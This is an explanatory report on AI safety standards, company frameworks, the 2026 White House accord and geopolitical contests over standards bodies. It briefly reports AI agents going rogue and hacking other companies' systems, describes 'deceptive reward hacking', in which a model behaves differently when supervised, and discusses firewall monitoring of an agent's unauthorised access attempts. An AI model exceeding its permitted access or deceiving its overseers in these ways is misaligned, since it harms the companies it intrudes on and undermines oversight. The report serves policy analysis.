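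ANSI's announcement gave no date for a draft or a vote, and neither ANSI nor INCITS appears to have announced one by early December. The "x" in the project's number presumably stands for a year still to be determined. The title suggests a framework for organisations rather than a test for models, so the standard may resemble ISO/IEC 42001 with a more specific list of hazards. The announcement mentions "increasingly autonomous" systems but not deception or hidden goals, which the committee could still choose to cover or leave out.

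### Company frameworks and California's law

Frontier developers began publishing their own safety rules in late 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains that, unlike traditional risk management, such frameworks have to prepare for capabilities and risks that do not exist yet. A typical framework names a dangerous capability and the safeguards the company will add once a model has it. The company chooses both and can usually revise them when it likes.

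Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed what these documents commit the companies to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for doing so. They could be a useful starting point for a standards committee, because outsiders wrote them and they apply equally to every company. But they assess a company's written promises, so a high score would be weak evidence of how safe its models are.

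California has turned these promises into legal duties. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a framework and comply with it, or they can face civil penalties. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name a standard or require anyone to meet one, so a developer can currently satisfy this duty by explaining how it uses fairly general documents such as ISO/IEC 42001. If INCITS finishes its project, there will be a national standard written specifically for frontier developers, and they will find it much harder to leave that standard out of their explanation. Following it would still be voluntary, but California could enforce a developer's promise to do so.

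SB 53 also gives companies a shared definition of catastrophic risk, based partly on incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses similar figures for systemic risk and maps to both the EU code and the California law, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These figures define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but they don't set an acceptable probability of one.

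*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 others, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. OpenAI's decision to write one framework for two jurisdictions supports this. A company that trains one model for the whole world has good reason to avoid keeping a separate set of rules for each government.

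### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check a framework only if they can see what the company does. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

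Embedded evaluators may notice what a certification audit would miss, such as a worrying test result that never reached the final report. They can also follow a model through training, which matters if risks now emerge before release. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their independence. A bank examiner works for the state and applies rules that the bank did not write, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully under rules that included assigning them at random and paying them from a central fund, an arrangement neither company has adopted.

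A standard could help here even without a test for alignment. It could specify which documents and systems evaluators may see, what a company may redact, and how long it may delay publication. Assessors could verify compliance with each of these requirements. Readers could then compare an evaluator's report on Anthropic with one on OpenAI, which is difficult while each company sets its own terms.

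### The White House accord

The newest rules are also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. The companies agreed to work to prevent such intrusions and to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. Working as intended is a large part of what alignment means, and there is no agreed method for assessing it.

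The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, announce a timetable for technical controls and hire an external auditor, though the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

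These "minimum internal standards" are company rules, because no recognised body approves them and no consensus procedure produced them. Each company can write its own minimum. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) is more favourable and sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though with questions still open. Londono may prove right, but only if the companies publish their minimums, since nobody can build a common standard from six confidential documents.

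According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models do not enter technical systems in unexpected ways. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the "critical areas" are not yet defined. "Unexpected" is also vague, but a company could make it precise. For the refund agent, the rule might be: "The agent shall connect only to the payment program, the order records and the warehouse system, and a separate firewall shall log and block every other attempt." An assessor could test the firewall and count the blocked attempts. The count would also give some evidence about the agent's inclinations, since repeated attempts to reach the payroll system would indicate a problem even if they all failed.

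Faisal says the task force and the companies now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. Because the Forum also backs the INCITS project, it is well placed to compare the six sets of internal standards and bring their common parts to the committee. If the standards turn out to be similar, INCITS will be able to work from something close to settled practice, although the developers will have settled it among themselves.

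## How states compete over AI standards

If INCITS finishes its standard for frontier developers, ANSI can propose the text to ISO and IEC. American companies would then have a good chance of getting an international standard that they already follow. Other governments want the same advantage. Governments cannot dictate an international standard, but they can pay for experts, choose which organisation to approach, and try to have their side write the first draft.

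### Why governments care

A manufacturer whose home rules match international standards can sell abroad without redesigning its product. Suppose a Chinese company makes facial recognition cameras, and Brazil bases its rules on an international standard that resembles the Chinese one. The company can ship the cameras it already makes, while an American competitor may have to change its software and pay for new tests.

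Patents can also make a standard valuable. A company whose patented technology becomes the global standard gets a head start on its competitors and can collect royalties from them (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). A royalty of 50 cents on each of a billion phones would bring in $500 million. Patents matter less for AI safety, because writing a risk assessment doesn't require a patented invention. They could matter more for the protocols AI agents use to exchange messages.

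Standards can also make some political choices easier than others. If a standard for face databases included a field for ethnicity, suppliers would build that field into their products, and a police force could search for members of a minority without ordering special software.

Trade law gives states another reason to take part, because a government that gets its own rule into an ISO standard makes the rule harder to challenge. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards, including those that are almost finished. A member may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to pursue a legitimate objective, such as national security or the protection of health. Under Article 2.5, a WTO panel must presume that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if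 it accords with an international standard and pursues one of the objectives listed in the agreement. The complaining country then has to prove otherwise.

The EU used to let companies sell only one species, common in European waters, as sardines, although an international food standard allowed names such as "Pacific sardines" for related fish. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade required the EU to base its regulation on the standard.

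AI laws are much less exposed to this kind of challenge. The agreement covers goods such as the camera, but a chatbot used over the internet is probably a service. Many of the AI standards also contain little that a law could contradict. A country could base its law on ISO/IEC 42001 and add strict limits on risk, since the standard sets none. The EU, which rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, could argue that the standard is an inappropriate way to protect the public because it is built around an organisation's own objectives. The WTO's Appellate Body has also had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

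### What each government wants in the text

China's Communist Party and State Council set out their general aims in the National Standardization Development Outline of October 2021, which includes AI among the technologies that need more work on standards. Its targets for 2025 included writing national standards in less than 18 months on average and converting more than 85 per cent of international standards into Chinese ones. The second target is hard to reconcile with the claim that China is trying to replace international rules with its own.

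Four Chinese government bodies followed in 2024 with guidelines on AI standards. The bodies wanted more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and Chinese participation in more than 20 international ones. The guidelines cover topics from chips and data to products and industrial uses. The governance section calls for requirements and test methods for robustness, reliability, traceability, fairness and explainability.

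In the United States, the Biden administration's 2023 standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies left the lead to companies. The government would support them with research money, training and more participation by its own experts. It also wanted AI to be trustworthy and its developers to take account of risk. The Trump administration kept the emphasis on companies, but it objected in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that international bodies, including ITU, had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told officials to promote approaches that encourage innovation and reflect American values, and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks.

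NIST's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its tasks include defending American technology against foreign regulation that the administration considers unnecessary. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on AI agents to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. NIST has also begun to write "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as testing and model documentation, which standards bodies can then develop. The administration wants companies to lead, but a government agency writes some of the first drafts, much as SAC does in China.

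The European Commission's 2022 strategy links international standards to competitiveness, less dependence on other countries and the protection of European values. The Commission was also worried about foreign influence within Europe. At ETSI, which writes telecommunications standards, companies vote directly, and some multinationals had collected a large number of votes. The EU therefore amended its standardisation regulation so that only national standards bodies take the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. Parliament and the Council can reconsider whose votes count when they take up the Commission's proposal to replace the whole regulation. The EU wants its AI standards to make the AI Act's requirements precise, including those that protect fundamental rights.

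Britain has no comparable law, so standards have a looser role there. In its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the government planned to direct companies first to general standards, like those on risk management, then to standards on particular issues such as bias and transparency, and finally to technical standards for each sector. BSI stayed in CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, so British experts still help write standards for the EU's AI law.

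All four governments want AI systems that people can test and rely on, and none has an obvious reason to oppose a clause requiring an agent to stop within two seconds. They disagree much more about what a model may say. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with. Some of the same answers might pass in China, where GB/T 45654-2025 limits content that violates "socialist core values". A single pass mark for political content would probably not satisfy both the American and Chinese governments.

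### China's 78 international standards

On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator, which oversees SAC, announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 general standards, covering subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 for particular sectors. The regulator also announced that China is translating 78 of its national AI standards into 12 languages, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

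Neither Xinhua nor People's Daily's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* ("Are China-led AI standards being used abroad?", 2026) gives the number of China-led standards already published. The examples that officials described to People's Daily are at very different stages.

| Stage | General | For one sector |
|---|---|---|
| Published | A process for managing data quality (ISO/IEC 5259-4) | Data and functions of digital city models; predictive maintenance, part 1; smart water management and its data |
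| Final draft | Several on affective computing, in which machines recognise and respond to emotions | No example |
| In development | Guidance on generative AI risks | AI in running smart cities; smart warehouses; smart sewage systems; AI in drinking-water services |
| Proposal or preliminary study | Security of services that run large models; eye tracking; interfaces for robots | No example |

China's total of 78 is large partly because the regulator counted work in many committees. In September 2024 SC 42 had only 76 published documents and projects in all, so China could not have reached 78 there even if it had led every one. SC 42 has grown since, but much of the Chinese work clearly took place elsewhere. The regulator coordinated 15 technical bodies on the sectoral standards alone. Those standards may be useful to a waterworks or a warehouse, but few of them can have much to do with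 whether a model deceives its users.

According to People's Daily, China now has 155 registered experts in SC 42 and heads two of its five working groups. If the committee is still about as large as it was in 2024, China supplies almost a fifth of its experts, but China has only one of about 45 votes.

Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told the newspaper that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the law. That would be a success for a Chinese-led project, although following a standard that serves only as a reference does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

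### How much a project leader decides

Chinese experts hold more posts in standards bodies than they used to. USSC's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), a report from an Australian research centre, found that China had become the most active participant in ISO and IEC, and that its leadership positions in their technical committees had increased between five and 17 times. Large multiples can come from a small base, but the report also found that China had overtaken the major Western powers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China participated in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 by the early 2020s.

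Posts give access to the drafting, but their effect on the text is harder to establish. A project leader usually prepares the first draft and suggests how to answer comments. This gives the leader some influence, because other experts tend to focus on the clauses in the draft and may not notice what is missing. But the leader can't push a clause through against determined opposition. Twelve negative votes can stop a full standard in SC 42, so China would need 11 allies to block a text it disliked. European countries could block one by themselves if 12 of them took part and agreed to vote against it.

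Some American observers think these rules overlook how a state can coordinate its experts. In testimony to a US government commission, Bowen described speeches in which Xi Jinping called standards the "first chess move" of global expansion and demanded stronger Party leadership over them. *China's rise as a standards power*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, lists several state bodies that direct Chinese standards work, with SAC in charge of overall strategy and project approval. Twenty Chinese experts from different companies might therefore support the same draft, even though ISO's rules say each serves in a personal capacity. The US Congress was worried enough about such coordination to order a study of it, CIRA's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022).

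Coordination at home seems to help countries influence international standards. Büthe and Mattli's research on ISO and IEC found that European companies generally had more influence than American ones, despite the size of the American economy. They attributed this to how countries organise standards domestically. A European country typically has one national body that collects companies' views early and presents them together, while the American system consists of many competing organisations. China's system is much more centralised than the American one, so it may bring similar benefits. If it does, that is as much a reason for the United States to organise its own standards work better as it is grounds for complaint about China.

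Based on expert interviews and an analysis of standards bodies' membership, the Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) found "no cause for concern" at the time that China might exert unfair influence, because the bodies had solid procedures for choosing standards on their merits. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* documents the growth in China's participation since then, but still describes the bodies as having mechanisms to balance national interests with technical quality.

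Counting committee posts and interviewing participants cannot show who wrote a particular sentence in a standard. That would require comparing successive drafts, which ISO does not normally publish. On the available evidence, China plausibly influences which subjects ISO and IEC committees work on, since few governments would spend an expert's time opposing an uncontroversial proposal, such as one on smart sewage systems. The fear that China can force its own requirements into the standards looks overstated.

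### Facial recognition at ITU

A company that expects resistance in one standards organisation can take its proposal to another. Huawei took New IP, its proposal for a redesigned internet, to ITU, whose members are states. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* calls ITU a focal point of China's efforts. According to Clingendael, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology represents China there, while SAC represents it in ISO and IEC.

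In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The drafts described possible uses, including by police in public places and by employers checking attendance. Human rights lawyers told the newspaper that such texts went beyond technical specifications and came close to recommending policies. The difference matters because a standard that lists uses can seem to approve them, which may encourage a ministry to buy the system for all of them. A requirement such as "the system shall match a face within one second" leaves open who should use it.

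The companies could have gone to ISO and IEC instead. Their joint subcommittee on biometrics writes standards for face images and for testing recognition systems. ANSI runs the subcommittee's secretariat, and Western experts have worked there for years. But the Financial Times noted that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, partly because they lack the resources to write their own. Chinese companies already supplied many of these countries with equipment.

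ITU's procedures can also make such proposals harder to notice. Most of its recommendations go through a fast procedure, in which ITU approves a text unless a member makes substantive comments within a few weeks. For texts with implications for policy or regulation, ITU formally consults governments and approves the text only if none of those at the meeting oppose it. A standard for a camera system can look purely technical and take the fast route, even though it may affect the public considerably. Officials from a small country who have dozens of drafts to read could easily miss it.

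ITU recommendations are voluntary, so a country can still ban police use of facial recognition. Chinese companies also didn't need a recommendation to sell their products. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Feldstein counted 63 countries to which they supplied AI surveillance technology, before the proposals at ITU could have had much effect. A standard may make the next sale easier and more respectable, but it would be hard to show that it changed a government's mind about surveillance.

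Companies from rival countries sometimes choose a standards forum together. SCMP's *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* reported that Chinese and US companies published two standards on generative AI security at an event in Geneva in 2024, through a non-profit called the World Digital Technology Academy. Researchers from Nvidia and other companies wrote one, and employees of the Chinese company Ant wrote the other. Security suits such cooperation because banks in Shanghai and New York both want their chatbots to resist attackers.

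### Guidance on the risks of generative AI

When Chinese officials announced the 78 standards, they drew particular attention to ISO/IEC TS 25568, which they called the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. The Chinese title in People's Daily directly translates SC 42's title, and *全球首个生成式AI风险应对指南，企业要怎么落地？* (桌面研究所, 2026), a Chinese commentary on how companies should use the guidance, gives the number. Singapore has made a similar claim about TS 42119-8, its project on testing generative AI. China's project was earlier, since its ballot was due to close in January 2025 and Singapore's closed in June.

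SAC's original proposal, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), is dated 8 April. It named a project leader from Alibaba and argued that existing standards covered neither the particular risks of generative AI nor who should deal with them. For example, a company that only develops a model can do little about a malicious user of someone else's app. The project briefly had another number, TS 25471, in the ISS (2024) catalogue. By the time ISO/IEC (2024) sent out a ballot form in October, SC 42 had replaced SAC as the proposer, but the project leader and scope were the same.

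The committee draft stage began on 8 May 2026, according to ISS (2026), more than eight months later than SAC had planned. The wording of the scope has not changed since April 2024, and to that extent the proposer determined what the document is about. But the Technical Specification that officials present as a Chinese achievement is unfinished, and because it is guidance, it will not oblige companies to do anything.

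ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, the outline that accompanied the proposal, covers risks close to those that concern alignment researchers. Its objective of human autonomy includes systems operating as intended, and it warns against "uncontrollable model autonomy". One of its examples is "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model learns to behave differently under supervision to get higher rewards. It lists training from human feedback as a source of this risk. ISO/IEC 42001 and TS 8200 address the problem much less directly. A project leader from Alibaba put the outline before the committee, which a reader worried only about Chinese political influence would probably not expect.

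The outline has headings for assessing the likelihood and consequences of each risk, and clauses on risk treatment and controls, but all of them are empty. SAC had to submit only an outline, so these gaps are normal. Filling them is much harder than naming the risk, because nobody has a reliable test for such deception.

The outline includes political values less conspicuously under accuracy, where it calls for generated content to be truthful and to "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". Under fairness, it calls for content to align with "various preferences in society". If most people in a country disapprove of same-sex marriage, a chatbot that follows mainstream values might refuse to help plan a same-sex wedding, while one that respects various preferences would help. The outline does not explain which objective should take priority.

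Vague wording such as "mainstream social values" makes agreement easier because each government can interpret it according to its own law. A Chinese regulator could read the phrase as socialist core values, and a Norwegian one could read it as equality and free speech. But two assessors from those countries could give opposite verdicts on the same answer, so the phrase cannot serve as a verifiable requirement. The phrase was in the outline before the working group began drafting, so negotiation did not produce its vagueness. SAC may have anticipated what other countries would accept, or it may have borrowed a familiar expression.

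SC 42 has avoided choosing between values before. AI Standards Hub's *Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (2022) records that the committee's 2022 report on the subject, TR 24368, is "not intended to advocate for any specific set of values". This is a sensible position for a committee whose members include democracies and one-party states. It leaves the difficult decisions to national laws, but it also lets a government present its own interpretation as the international one. When TS 25568 comes out, readers can check whether it still includes the phrase "mainstream social values" and whether it still includes the passages on deception. The final wording would be better evidence of Chinese influence than the number of projects China has led.

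China is also spreading its national standards directly, which does not require consensus at ISO. People's Daily reports that China has published the first 15 of its AI standards in foreign languages, including Khmer and Lao, and has started joint standardisation projects with Cambodia and Laos. China is also working with Russia on methods for testing the capabilities of large models. If a Lao ministry adopts a translated Chinese standard, it can keep the definitions and pass marks unchanged. Other countries do not vote on the text, so it does not need the vague phrases that made agreement possible at ISO.

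## What past contests over compatibility standards show

Some of the best-documented contests over standards concern compatibility, such as which protocol computers should use to exchange data. Governments, companies and committees have all tried to settle them, and each has sometimes failed. Once a compatibility standard is well ahead, users have their own reasons to adopt it, which is true of few safety standards.

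### Why one standard tends to win

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. The effect is direct for a messaging app, because each new user is another person to message. It is indirect for a games console, because more owners attract more game makers, and their games attract more owners. A technology's installed base is the products and users it already has.

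Suppose Anna and her ten friends all use the same messaging app, and each friend she can reach is worth €1 a month to her. A new app has extra features worth €3 a month, but nobody wants to use two apps. If x friends move, the new app is worth 3 + x to her and the old one 10 − x, so she gains by moving only if at least four friends do. Her friends face the same choice. They will all move, and each be €3 a month better off, if they expect the others to move, but they will all keep the worse app if they expect the others to stay.

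*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) draws on earlier work by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian to describe standards wars as races for early adopters, in which companies also try to influence beliefs about who will win. Sony built a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation console to help the format beat HD-DVD. Buyers who fear choosing the losing format may wait. For example, the announcement of DIVX, a rival to DVD, temporarily slowed DVD's adoption.

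Economists disagree about how often the worse technology wins. Some cite the QWERTY keyboard as an example, but others dispute the evidence and expect people to switch whenever switching would leave them better off. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that anyone can easily settle this, because researchers cannot randomly choose which technology gets an early lead.

### Two kinds of agreement

Companies or states may all want a common standard and still disagree about which one to adopt. Krasner (1991) argued in *Global Communications and National Power* that disputes over global communications were mainly of this kind. States disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no state can do better without another doing worse. He explained the results by the states' interests and relative power.

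Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, make AI agents for shops, and each has its own protocol for connecting an agent to a payment program. If both adopt the same protocol, each gains €2 million, and the company that designed it gains another €1 million. Neither gains anything if they use different protocols. MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes* uses the same numbers to illustrate this type of game.

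| Gains in € million | Birch uses Alder's protocol | Birch uses its own |
|---|---|---|
| Alder uses its own | Alder 3, Birch 2 | 0 each |
| Alder uses Birch's | 0 each | Alder 2, Birch 3 |

If the companies settle on Alder's protocol, Birch's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it went back to its own protocol, so it stays with Alder's even though it lost the argument. Nobody has to inspect Birch for compliance, because an agent that departs from the shared protocol will not connect.

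This holds only while compatibility is worth more than going alone. If Birch could earn €2.5 million with its own protocol, it would leave. Farrell and Simcoe point out that almost any way of choosing a standard works well when the designer's bonus is small, but a large bonus makes each company push hard for its own technology.

Now suppose Alder and Birch consider a safety rule under which each would spend €2 million preventing criminals from using its agent to defraud the other. Each company's work would save the other €3 million but bring no benefit to the company doing it.

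| Gains in € million | Birch does the work | Birch skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Alder does the work | 1 each | Alder −2, Birch 3 |
| Alder skips it | Alder 3, Birch −2 | 0 each |

The two companies face the same dilemma as the two factories on the river. Each gains €1 million if both keep the agreement, but either can raise its gain to €3 million by quietly dropping the work. Breaches are also harder to notice than in the protocol game, because an agent without the protection still connects and pays refunds.

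A penalty of more than €2 million would make the work worthwhile whatever the other company did. If auditors catch only one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed €20 million, and if nobody can test for a breach, no penalty is large enough. When the work protects only the public, the companies have no reason to sign, because each would pay €2 million and get nothing back.

### OSI against TCP/IP

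The internet runs on a set of protocols called TCP/IP, but in the 1980s many governments backed a rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). In *The Internet That Wasn't*, Russell (2013) traces the split to 1975, when the CCITT, the forerunner of ITU's standardization sector, rejected an international research group's design for moving data between networks. The telephone engineers who dominated the CCITT considered the design too risky and untested. The research group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and joined ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Bob Kahn directed the development of TCP/IP within a small community of contractors.

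Other members of the group went to ISO, which set up a committee in 1977. Its computer experts wanted each packet of data to travel independently, while telephone companies wanted a fixed connection, as in a phone call. The committee included both as options, which made OSI larger and more complicated. Delegates also complained about small points of wording, such as the difference between "will comply" and "should comply". ISO published the basic model in 1984, and standards for particular functions followed.

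In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy only computers that used OSI, starting in August 1990. By then TCP/IP was already practical. ARPA and another defence agency had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. On 1 January 1983 ARPA had stopped supporting its network's older protocol, so contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Companies could implement TCP/IP for free but had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the de facto standard.

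Russell mainly blames OSI's open procedures, which admitted everyone with an interest in the result, including IBM, whose delegates skilfully steered the talks to suit its business. In an email titled *OSI*, Chiappa (2013), an internet engineer who remembered the contest, found this account fairly accurate but thought it underrated TCP/IP's head start in users. The two explanations are complementary, because each year of argument at ISO gave TCP/IP another year to gain users.

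Internet engineers were proud of working differently. According to Russell's *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*, David Clark coined its title phrase in 1992. The same year, some of the internet's leaders wanted to use an OSI protocol to solve a problem with addresses, and the engineers revolted. Russell sees the revolt as a sign of prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, disagrees. He was on the internet's steering group at the time and thought the protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders picked it before the community had finished comparing the candidates.

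TCP/IP also had government money and a government order behind it, so its success was not simply a victory of users over governments. ARPA's order worked because the software existed and any contractor who refused would lose a network it already used. The Department of Commerce, by contrast, told agencies to buy into a network that few people were on yet.

### WAPI against 802.11i

Attackers could easily break Wi-Fi's first encryption scheme, which relied on a short key that everyone on a network shared. While IEEE, the engineers' association, worked on a replacement called 802.11i, the Chinese government organised a rival, WAPI. In *WAPI*, Gao (2008) follows the dispute from both sides.

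China published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003 and then announced that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless equipment without it. Its encryption algorithm was a state secret, which the government shared with only 11 Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Foreign manufacturers would have to work through one of these companies, often a competitor. After protests, the government gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004 to comply.

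The plan depended on foreign companies being unwilling to give up the Chinese market. But Broadcom, the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, warned that it might stay out of China rather than risk disclosing its technology, and Intel announced in April 2004 that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. China had no good substitute, because the only certified Chinese products, from the computer maker Founder, were too expensive and did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment.

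Three senior US officials also wrote to Beijing, complaining that no other country required a particular encryption standard for general consumer use (Rollins 2004, *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi*). According to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), China agreed on 21 April 2004 to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise WAPI in response to comments and take part in international standards work. Gao adds that the United States promised in return to ease some export restrictions.

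China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC, where it competed with 802.11i. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese representatives before a meeting in Florida in November 2004. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda and the Chinese delegation walked out. In the ballot that closed on 7 March 2006, only 8 of 30 countries voted for WAPI, well short of the 20 needed for a two-thirds majority, while 24 of 31 voted for 802.11i. The percentages in InformationWeek (22 for WAPI and 86 for 802.11i) do not match these counts, but they also show a clear defeat for WAPI.

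Some voters said they could not check WAPI's security because China had not disclosed the algorithm, which might have contained a backdoor. They also worried that WAPI would not work with existing equipment. IEEE had told them that more than 200 million devices could already use 802.11i. *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused*, a blog post from the following week, quotes Chinese officials who accused IEEE of "dirty tricks", and some voters did complain of intense lobbying. Fairer meetings might have won WAPI a few more votes, but it would still have been incompatible with those 200 million devices.

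ISO/IEC published 802.11i in December 2006 (ISO/IEC, 2006) and deleted the WAPI project in April 2007. China submitted WAPI again in October 2009, but IEEE 802, the committee responsible for Wi-Fi, replied that the proposal did not prove its claim of serious security loopholes in existing networks. Within China, the government had already used its buying power in a more modest way, requiring public bodies from the end of 2005 to give priority to Chinese wireless technology when they bought equipment.

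### Office Open XML against OpenDocument

Committee votes mattered much more in the contest between two document formats. OpenDocument was already an international standard when Ecma, an industry association, submitted Microsoft's Office Open XML to JTC 1 in December 2006. Microsoft didn't need ISO to create a market for its format, because Microsoft Office already used it. But governments were choosing formats too, and *Failed Microsoft Diplomacy* (Opinio Juris, 2007) mentions tens of millions of dollars in contracts that apparently depended on the result.

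The OOXML text ran to 6,000 pages and went through a fast-track process, in which national bodies vote on a draft that an outside organisation has already completed. In Sweden, Microsoft partners who had taken no part in earlier discussions paid the fee and joined the deciding meeting, which voted 25 to 6 in favour, with 3 abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). Microsoft acknowledged in *Open XML* that an employee had emailed two partners asking them to take part, and that the email also mentioned marketing activities and extra support. It said the employee withdrew the email within hours. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote because one participant had apparently voted more than once, and then abstained, according to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007).

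*Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007), by the digital rights group EDRi, lists accusations similar to those in Sweden from Switzerland, Germany, Portugal and elsewhere. Malta, Azerbaijan and Ivory Coast also joined the international committee suspiciously late, according to Opinio Juris. Even so, the draft missed both voting thresholds when the ballot closed on 2 September 2007, according to Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007).

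ISO (2008) describes how the draft then recovered. National bodies had submitted 3,500 comments, which raised just over 1,000 separate issues. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008. At eight hours a day, they had about two and a half minutes per issue, so they discussed the main ones and settled the rest by voting. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did for the draft to pass.

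*Office Open XML Officially Approved As International Standard* (Mara, 2008) reports that 24 participating members voted for the standard, 8 voted against and 9 abstained. Because abstentions do not count, support was 75 per cent. If three of the 24 had voted against, the draft would have failed. The narrow margin makes late joiners a serious concern, but it does not prove that they decided the result. Thomasnet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard* reports that appeals by Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela failed, and that publication could go ahead in August 2008.

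The vote gave Microsoft's format the same formal status as OpenDocument, but it did not settle which one people should use. This left two international standards for the same job, even though the procedure was meant to promote compatibility.

### New IP at ITU

Huawei's New IP challenged the protocols that had beaten OSI. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telephone operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on a new protocol for future networks. They argued that the existing protocols would not cope with uses such as holographic calls. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TCP/IP, replied in March 2020 that engineers could extend these protocols, and that a separate system would probably create networks that could not work together. Several Western governments also objected, partly because they feared the design would give states more control over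 what people do online.

ITU did not adopt New IP. The proposal's backers had chosen an organisation of states, where political alliances matter more than they do among internet engineers, but those alliances also worked against them. Approval alone would not have secured wide adoption, because an operator that switched to New IP would still have had to reach billions of devices that used the old protocol, and ITU could not have ordered anybody to replace those devices.

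### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main compatibility standard for AI agents, spread without a vote in any standards body. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Connecting 10 models to 50 tools could take 500 separate connectors without a common protocol, but 60 are enough with one, because each model and each tool needs only its own. The maker of a shop's payment program, for example, can write one MCP server that agents built on any of the models can use.

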